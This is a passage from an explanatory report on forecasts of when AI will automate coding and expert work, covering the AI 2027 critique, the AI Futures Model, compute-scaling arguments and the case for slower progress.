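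The same calculation can be repeated with newer figures, starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026 and assuming that an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Kokotajlo lowered his own requirement from three years to one in April 2026. To go from 3.1 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 645. That is about 9.3 doublings, which would take about 37 months at four months each.

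If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The total for n doublings, in months, is:

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

For 9.3 doublings this gives about 25 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028 instead of May 2029. The starting point, first doubling time and requirement are unchanged. The next table shows the same calculation for other requirements.

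| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Months, if each doubling takes 4 months | Months, if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 | 18 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 | 25 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 | 27 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | 51 | 29 |

Raising the requirement from one work-year to ten adds only about four months on the accelerating curve, because the later doublings are so short, compared with more than a year if the doubling time were constant. The total can never exceed 40 months, however long the required horizon. It also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each were 5% shorter, reaching one work-year would take about 30 months, and at 15% it would take about 21.

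### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal examined the timelines forecast and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, mainly criticizing the accelerating curve. In the original model, the horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon therefore became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. The model also used a fixed 10% figure, with no range or explanation for the choice.

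METR's data could not settle which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points and found that they matched almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also found the reasons given for the curve unpersuasive. One was that each doubling might need fewer new skills, since people have less to learn in going from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because long projects offer far fewer examples to learn from. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that correcting for this would make recent progress look slower, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

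The code also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and applied this to every curve. Even the "exponential" version, which was supposed to have a constant doubling time, therefore accelerated. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola's own estimate of AI's contribution over roughly that period was only 3% to 30%.

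*AI 2027* favored its second forecasting method, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding that a table listed those dates. titotal also showed that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast had not come from the model.

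Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They apologised for the graph, promised to explain the automation assumption and their adjusted RE-Bench dates more clearly, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They thought leaving out important influences for lack of data would make the forecast worse. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They said that someone confident that the curve did not accelerate by itself should have a lower estimate, but would still get more than 10%.

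*The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's criticism of the curve but defends using imperfect models. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

titotal was right that the data could not justify this particular curve. The same data cannot rule out acceleration, though, and a constant doubling time is also an assumption about the future. A forecaster in that position should show the dates that several curves produce, and be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on one of them.

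With Lifland's inputs, the new model published in December 2025 put a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to AI speeding up research less before that milestone. The old model had ignored that software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas, and a bug had exaggerated the benefit from partly capable AI. Three other changes added roughly a year each: updated estimates of the time horizon trend, slower growth in compute and staff, and counting the compute that experiments need.

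The accelerating curve is still the default, although users can now change it. With Kokotajlo's inputs at the time, a constant doubling time delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A constant doubling time of four months, the faster pace seen in recent AI models, put it in 2030. Kokotajlo thought the recent speed-up was more likely to have come from companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, than from an accelerating curve. He also thought companies could not keep expanding it so quickly.

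### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model, called the AI Futures Model, treats AI research as a loop:

1. Effective compute determines how capable AI is. The model converts it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that multiplying effective compute by ten always adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the authors put the leading AI at 161, rising by 15 points a year.
2. More capable AI does more of the coding. The model combines human coders and AI agents across tasks of varying difficulty to estimate coding uplift.
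3. Coders need compute to run experiments, so faster coding helps less and less if the supply of chips does not keep up. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The resulting research makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns as good ideas become harder to find.
5. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, and the loop begins again.

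In the original version, better software took effect immediately. An August 2026 revision added the time a company needs to train a new model with the improved methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The model runs this loop many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates. Some inputs rest on data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. They then adjust the results for influences the model leaves out. Lifland, for example, allows extra time for a shortage of training data and for mistakes nobody has found yet. He shortens his estimate for the period after coding is automated, because the model doesn't account for AI speeding up chip production. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

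To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute one requires. Older forecasts often based this estimate on the human brain. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project instead looks at how useful or capable AI has been at each level of effective compute so far and extends the trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used three such trends.

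### Time horizon, uplift and revenue

The original model used only the time horizon. METR can measure it fairly directly, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and the predicted date can shift by years depending on the shape of the curve. The authors looked for other measures because of these two weaknesses.

They now prefer coding uplift, which covers only a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and, in the simplest version, assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

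The requirement is easier to judge than a time horizon because the definition of an automated coder refers to how useful AI is to a company, but today's uplift is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4, which Lifland and colleagues suspect is too high. Using Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder would be 33 months away if current uplift were 1.2 and 13 months away if it were 4.

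These waits are usually shorter in the full model, because AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the productivity gain from AI grows faster as AI takes over the last coding tasks.

The third trend is revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The authors extend this trend to a guess at how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. If that were 100 times today's revenue, AI would need to gain another 30 points, which would take two years at the current rate. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers, as well as on AI capability. The authors expect growth to slow, so they assume revenue is rising five- to sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years.

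All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen his inputs before seeing the results, although *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the three methods share the rest of the model. If the model overestimates how fast effective compute will grow, all three dates will be too early.

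The forecasts still depend heavily on the choice of inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. All of these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not make them wrong.

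Within three months, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress had exceeded the model's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Among only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The dates were later when the futures also had to match the smaller speed-up estimated for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

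The February 2027 result is less reliable than the simpler results. If the model was wrong about how much AI would speed up research by late 2026, its few matching futures may have matched for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to what comes next. A search for the cause of the error reached no firm conclusion.

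## The case that continued scaling is enough

AI could reach expert level by 2030 without first taking over AI research. AI companies have used several times more computation each year, and their systems have kept improving as a result. A few more years of the same growth might be enough. Benjamin Todd made this argument in March 2025 in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, and updated it in October 2026. He thinks AI may also speed up its own development, which would bring the date forward, but most of his argument doesn't depend on this.

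### Todd's four drivers

Todd attributes recent progress to larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and better agent software.

In pretraining, a developer has a neural network predict missing pieces of text and adjusts its internal values ("parameters") to bring its predictions closer to the original. With more compute, the network can have more parameters and learn from more text, so it picks up more abstract patterns. Todd estimates that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows about twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold (12⁵) over five years. It increased about 300,000-fold from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4. Todd expects another increase of that size to be possible by around 2028, although pretraining has grown more slowly since companies found other good uses for their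 compute.

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The developer gives it problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, lets it write out its reasoning, and adjusts it to favour reasoning that led to a correct answer. Early models made too many mistakes for this to work. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1, trained this way, scored 70%, about as well as the PhDs. Developers can also train the next model on correct solutions, and it can then solve harder problems.

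A finished model also does better if it thinks for longer. GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour. OpenAI used more than 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) on a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and nobody has yet formally validated its claimed solution. Developers can then train a new model to immediately give the answers that took the earlier model a long time to reach, and let the new model think for longer too.

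Agent software gives a model memory and tools, and runs it in a loop in which it plans, acts, checks the result and revises the plan. Small gains in reliability matter a lot when a task has many steps. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 12% of bookings, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden jump in usefulness, as it did when coding agents improved in early 2026.

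Todd also expects at least one new driver by 2030, because researchers start looking for one when an old one weakens. Reasoning models arrived just as many people thought gains from pretraining were running out, but a handful of past successes doesn't guarantee another. In October 2026, Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four existing drivers were still working, so he hadn't yet needed a new one, and that his own forecasts had mostly been too low.

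### What the trend implies for 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, launched in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This table extends that figure from mid-2025 to mid-2030 at several growth rates.

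| Growth in training compute | Largest run in mid-2030 | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 78,000 |
| Fourfold a year | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 26,000 |
| Threefold a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6,000 |
| Threefold until the end of 2028, then 1.5-fold | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2,100 |

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for one such run. Yet reaching that scale requires training compute to grow only threefold a year from Grok 4, well below the recent rate. If no undisclosed run had used more compute than Grok 4 by mid-2026, growth would have to be nearly fourfold a year over the remaining four years.

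Epoch AI expects a cluster big enough for such a run to cost more than $100 billion. Another Epoch paper, covered in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. A cluster costs much more than one training run because a run uses the chips for only a few months of their working life. 80,000 Hours estimates that a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $6 billion on a $60 billion cluster.

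Growth in compute doesn't by itself show that AI will match top experts. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted only that many sciences would have AI assistants by 2030 comparable to the coding assistants of the time, and that these would eventually make people 10% to 20% more productive at the tasks they helped with. Its expectations for mathematics proved much too cautious. It thought AI might soon help mathematicians flesh out their proofs, and a year later OpenAI claimed that a model had solved more than 100 open problems.

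Todd also extends trends in what AI can do, which brings his argument closer to expert-level AI. METR's 80% time horizon was about three hours in September 2026, and at the recent pace it would reach a month of human work in 2028 and several years of work one or two years after that. But METR's tasks come mostly from software and AI research, so applying the trend to most other jobs needs separate evidence.

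### Which input runs short first

AI developers have found money more easily than sceptics expected. Epoch AI reasoned that their revenue could justify clusters costing $100 billion if it kept growing at its recent rate, which Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts at threefold a year. Growth has since been faster. According to 80,000 Hours, revenue from frontier AI grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year.

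Scaling another hundredfold beyond the runs planned for 2028 would cost trillions. Revenue would grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion in about two years if it tripled annually, or in 16 months if it grew 5.5-fold a year. Todd extends the trend to $10 trillion around 2030 and infers that AI earning that much would be close to AGI. But $10 trillion is almost a tenth of the world's output, and customers would pay it only if AI were already doing a large share of office work. The revenue forecast therefore assumes much of what it is supposed to show. Companies can pay for scaling from present revenue and investment until about 2028, but further scaling depends on AI having become far more useful by then.

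Chips are harder to buy quickly at any price. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) found that manufacturers were short of advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data. It still projected enough capacity by 2030 to devote the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, to one training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the same ratio, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 11 million chips.

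That is more than half of the world's AI computing power at the time of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which put the total at about 20 million H100 equivalents. The total is growing about threefold a year. The leading developers use less than half of it, so they can also grow by raising their share. Once their share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

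The same kind of limit applies one step earlier, in the factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Its output of them has grown much faster than its total production because it switched capacity from phone chips to AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so one more doubling would use up the rest. After that, TSMC would have to build new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at full capacity, ASML might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If each chip also became 30% more efficient annually, compute would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A tenfold increase would then take about five years, compared with about two if compute tripled each year.

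Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identified electricity as the first likely constraint, ahead of chip manufacturing. The largest single training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports that total US capacity for AI could rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50.

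By late 2026, chips looked like a tighter limit than electricity. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so 80,000 Hours thinks companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Epoch AI points out that companies can also build solar farms with batteries or their own gas plants, and spread one training run over several sites. It doubts that power will be a bottleneck before 2028. After that, even rich companies would have trouble getting enough. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay level, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%.

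The supply of text is also limited. Epoch AI found enough public human writing to keep scaling until at least 2027 and expected text on the web to grow by only 50% by 2030. Reinforcement learning eases this limit because models generate their own training data by solving problems. Developers instead need realistic practice tasks, and 80,000 Hours considers better virtual environments a major source of recent gains. Such tasks are easy to produce when a computer can check the result, but much harder for work such as business strategy, where judging an answer is slow and unreliable.

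Researchers may be the last input to run short. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing at that rate for long. Todd expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s. Slower growth in compute would also hold researchers back by leaving them fewer chips for experiments.

The case for continued scaling is therefore strong until about 2028 and much weaker afterwards. Todd concludes that AGI is unusually likely to arrive in the years around 2030, and that if it hasn't come by about 2032, the chance in each later year will be lower. He puts the chance of transformative AI within the next few years at about 40%, the chance of a slower path that reaches it before 2036 at 30%, and the chance of everything else at 30%. He says he could change any of these figures by 25 points depending on the day.

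### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks AI developers are using up their most efficient ways of turning compute into capability. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two graphs OpenAI published with o1 of scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics exam. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because each tenfold increase in compute raises scores by a roughly constant amount, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute.

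Reinforcement learning has still produced gains for little extra compute, because it started as a tiny part of the total. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning adds 0.01. The next table shows what happens as a developer repeatedly multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten.

| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total |
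|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Each row brings roughly the same improvement, but the early rows add almost no compute, while the later ones multiply the total. xAI suggested that it had reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025. Todd agrees that the early period is over, because by October 2026 reinforcement learning took up most training compute and so can now grow only as fast as the total.

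That leaves longer thinking, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 on tasks so long that it failed half of them. Grok 4 cost 40 cents on the tasks that suited it best and $13 on tasks near its limit. Ord concluded that part of the rise in time horizons came from spending that users could not afford. He warned that he had few models to compare and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models might be too high.

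In February 2026, Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, because developers still had some room to expand reinforcement learning and new chips were on the way. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred.

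Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks need more computation when a model is used, but argues that they don't stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took one OpenAI model 43 million tokens in April 2025 and another 5 million that December. The second model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The estimate may be too high, since small, cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

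Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, and Ord had only a few data points. Reinforcement learning has probably also become more efficient since o1. In one study, which used much less compute, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Falling costs address Ord's worry about how long AI will stay expensive, but not his worry about how expensive it will be at first. Suppose that in January 2029 an AI can do some expert's job at 30 times the expert's pay. If the cost falls five- to tenfold a year, it will match the expert's pay between mid-2030 and early 2031. A forecast that requires AI to cost no more than a person could therefore miss its 2030 date by a few weeks, while one that allows five times the cost would be met by early 2030.

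*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if investment stopped growing relative to the economy, because better algorithms would multiply it by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4. Assuming that algorithms would keep improving at that rate is probably too optimistic, though, because researchers have found better ones partly by running more experiments on more chips.

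METR's study of Anthropic complicates the prediction about 2027, though nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported in November 2026 that METR had "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's faster progress, and had found no shortage of compute or data holding the company back. If the main cause is AI's help with research, as METR suspects, progress could stay fast even if Ord is right about scaling. Todd's claim that scaling alone is enough would also become harder to test, because the trends he extends would already include AI's help.

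### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies can also choose to slow AI down, even if chips and money are plentiful. In 2026 some AI companies paused training or held back models over safety concerns. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up.

None of this had clearly slowed progress by December. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a study that ran from mid-August to late October, though KSL reports that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks. The study covers only one company and ends about six weeks after Amodei's essay, so it can't show what the call will eventually achieve. Short pauses would also be hard to detect. If time horizons double every four months and every leading company stops for three weeks, horizons will be about 11%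 shorter than they would have been, probably too small a difference to see in METR's data.

A longer halt would matter much more, although it might delay AI by less than its own length, because companies that kept buying chips while training stopped could resume with far more compute. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium, which would last until society decided there was a compelling case for ending it, to a pause that ends automatically. He accepts that companies could also build up compute under a moratorium, or work just below the permitted limit, ready to race once the moratorium was lifted. To counter the build-up of compute, he suggests extending the restrictions to the few firms that make essential chipmaking equipment.

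Many forecasters state their dates "assuming no deliberate slowdown". Evidence about compute and benchmarks is little help in predicting what a president or a court will do. The condition also makes disagreements easier to understand, because without it a median of 2035 could mean that the forecaster thinks AI is technically difficult or that they expect governments to intervene. And people deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what would happen if they didn't. A forecast that assumed they would act could make action seem unnecessary.

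The drawback is that readers overlook the condition. Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen as a common mistake about AI timelines. Todd's 40% estimate applies only "absent a major pause". Someone who accepts that estimate but sees a 25% chance of a pause long enough to rule out his fast scenario should put the overall chance at 30%.

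## The case for slower progress

AI could fall short of the fast scenarios even if chips stay plentiful and nobody orders a pause. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think systems built on language models lack something that general expert work needs, which would delay AI that can do such work. Other researchers point out that a job's tasks are linked, so AI could excel at most of them without replacing the worker. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the economy will need decades to adapt to it.

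### What language models may be missing

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to pursue an alternative to language models, so both his money and his reputation are at stake.

LeCun thinks the missing part is a "world model", which predicts what the world will be like after an action. A system with one can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before acting. In a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he said that such systems would have to learn from video, audio and other noisy data that language-model developers tend to ignore. His design, described in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It builds an internal representation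 of its surroundings and makes its predictions there, so it can ignore detail that doesn't matter. For example, it could predict that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break, without predicting the path of each splinter.

LeCun supports this with a data comparison, described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

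Equal numbers of bytes don't contain equal amounts of useful information, though. Most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and people blind from birth become lawyers and mathematicians without any of this visual data. Leading models also no longer learn from text alone. Many learn from images, and reinforcement learning lets them learn from their own attempts at problems. Even if LeCun is right about text, current methods may not be a dead end.

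Some of LeCun's more specific claims now look wrong. In a podcast interview covered by Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he said that a language model has a gigantic memory but doesn't invent new solutions. But OpenAI claims that one of its models has solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics, and a model can't retrieve solutions that didn't exist. Some of these solutions may be wrong or rest on overlooked papers, but LeCun's claim fails if even a handful hold up.

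A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. But he thinks AI is nowhere close to making surprising connections between seemingly unrelated fields, as great scientists have. One reason, he suggests as a hypothesis that still needs testing, is that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, even overnight, and current AI systems can't.

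LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he accepts that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but calls them essentially useless for signals such as industrial video. He thinks this is why nobody has a household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. If he is right, the rapid scenario will not happen by 2030, but TED-AI still could, because it requires no physical work.

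Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), he wrote that AGI probably won't arrive this decade and that even Kokotajlo now agreed. Kokotajlo has since brought his median forward to before 2030, so Marcus can no longer cite him in support, though Marcus's prediction is still unresolved.

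Forecasts for 2030 depend most on whether language models can automate AI research without the missing ingredient. If they can, automated researchers might then find it, just as Kokotajlo expects them to fix other weaknesses. Otherwise, AI could keep improving at code and mathematics while companies wait for people to discover a new method, and forecasters can't extrapolate the date of that discovery from trends in computing power.

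### Why excelling at most tasks may not replace the worker

AEI's *The economics of AI and the impending robot takeover part I* points out that truck drivers also load cargo and check that the paperwork is complete. A self-driving truck would take over driving, the largest task, but the haulage company would still need someone to do the others.

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it. Deciding includes understanding what customers need. Delivery includes testing, maintenance, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, engineers would be 1.5 times as productive, far short of the tenfold gain some people expect from coding agents.

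Much of the remaining work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. A lawyer may know which arguments a particular judge dislikes, and a model can't learn this from documents that don't mention it. Responsibility is another obstacle, because a hospital needs someone accountable for a diagnosis even if AI is usually right. One expert in the LEAP survey, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that would become visible only once AI had greatly sped up the work around them.

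Even when AI can do every task, small error rates compound. An AI that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Checking and retrying can raise this rate substantially. In the table below, someone checks each step, and the AI repeats it if the check finds an error. Each new attempt has the same 95% chance of success, and the check never rejects correct work.

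| Checking and retrying | Chance that one step ends up correct | Chance that all 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
| Check finds half of the errors, one retry | 97.4% | 59% |
| Check finds 90% of the errors, one retry | 99.3% | 86% |
| Check finds every error, one retry | 99.75% | 95% |
| Check finds every error, two retries | 99.99% | 99.8% |

The quality of the check matters more than the number of retries. If the check finds only half the errors, the chance of success is 59% even with unlimited retries, because the AI doesn't retry steps whose errors the check missed.

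Retrying also fails if the AI makes the same mistake every time. Narayanan notes that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the others, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. Both agents would get the same benchmark score. He considers the consistent agent much more useful, because a company can give it only the tasks it handles well. But if checking answers is easy and reliable, three attempts would raise the unpredictable agent's success rate to 97%, while the consistent one would stay at 70%. METR saw both patterns in GPT-5, so retrying would help only on the tasks it sometimes solved.

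Some steps, such as deleting a company's live database, cannot be undone. Checking and retrying therefore work best in software, where automated tests find many errors within seconds and engineers can undo most changes. They help much less with business strategy, where a mistake may take years to show.

Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy in models that three leading companies released over about two years. They looked at whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes, recognised their own failures and avoided irreversible damage. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that can't recognise its own failures needs someone else to check its work, which limits how much work it can take over.

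But keeping a person in the process doesn't protect everyone's job. If AI instantly did 19 of a job's 20 equally long tasks, one worker could do the work of 20. Employers would need the same number of workers only if customers wanted 20 times as much.

Demand for a profession's work has sometimes grown enough to maintain employment despite AI. About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists nearly extinct within five years, but Narayanan reports that their employment has grown even though they use AI enthusiastically. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable although AI came close to human quality nearly ten years ago. People still do part of the work in both professions. If AI could do all the work more cheaply, meeting the extra demand would no longer require more people.

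In May 2026, the journalist Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any 2022 job from start to finish, including translation and customer support. Chollet's claim is about whole jobs done without supervision, so it could be true even if AI already does most of the work in some of them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and consider it as transformative as the Industrial Revolution but, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, expect the transformation to take decades. They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages, shown here with Narayanan's example of software engineering.

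| Stage | Example in software | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Better language models | Research and computing power |
| Products | Coding agents | Making models reliable and fitting them into existing systems |
| Early adoption | Engineers learn to direct agents instead of accepting whatever they produce | How fast people learn and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Firms might write their own tailored software and stop buying standard products | Changes to organisations, laws and professional rules |

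Adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan thinks it has barely begun even in software. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. They gained much more when they gave up the old layout, put power wherever they needed it and arranged the machines along an assembly line. The whole change took about 40 years, partly because factories also had to train and hire workers differently.

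In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that their case for slow effects doesn't depend on AI hitting a technical limit. They think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in their view. Better AI can't by itself change laws or hospital procedures, or shorten medical trials that have to follow patients for years. US air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

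They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that even if an AI company automates its own research, the obstacles outside the company remain. But they acknowledge that their thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

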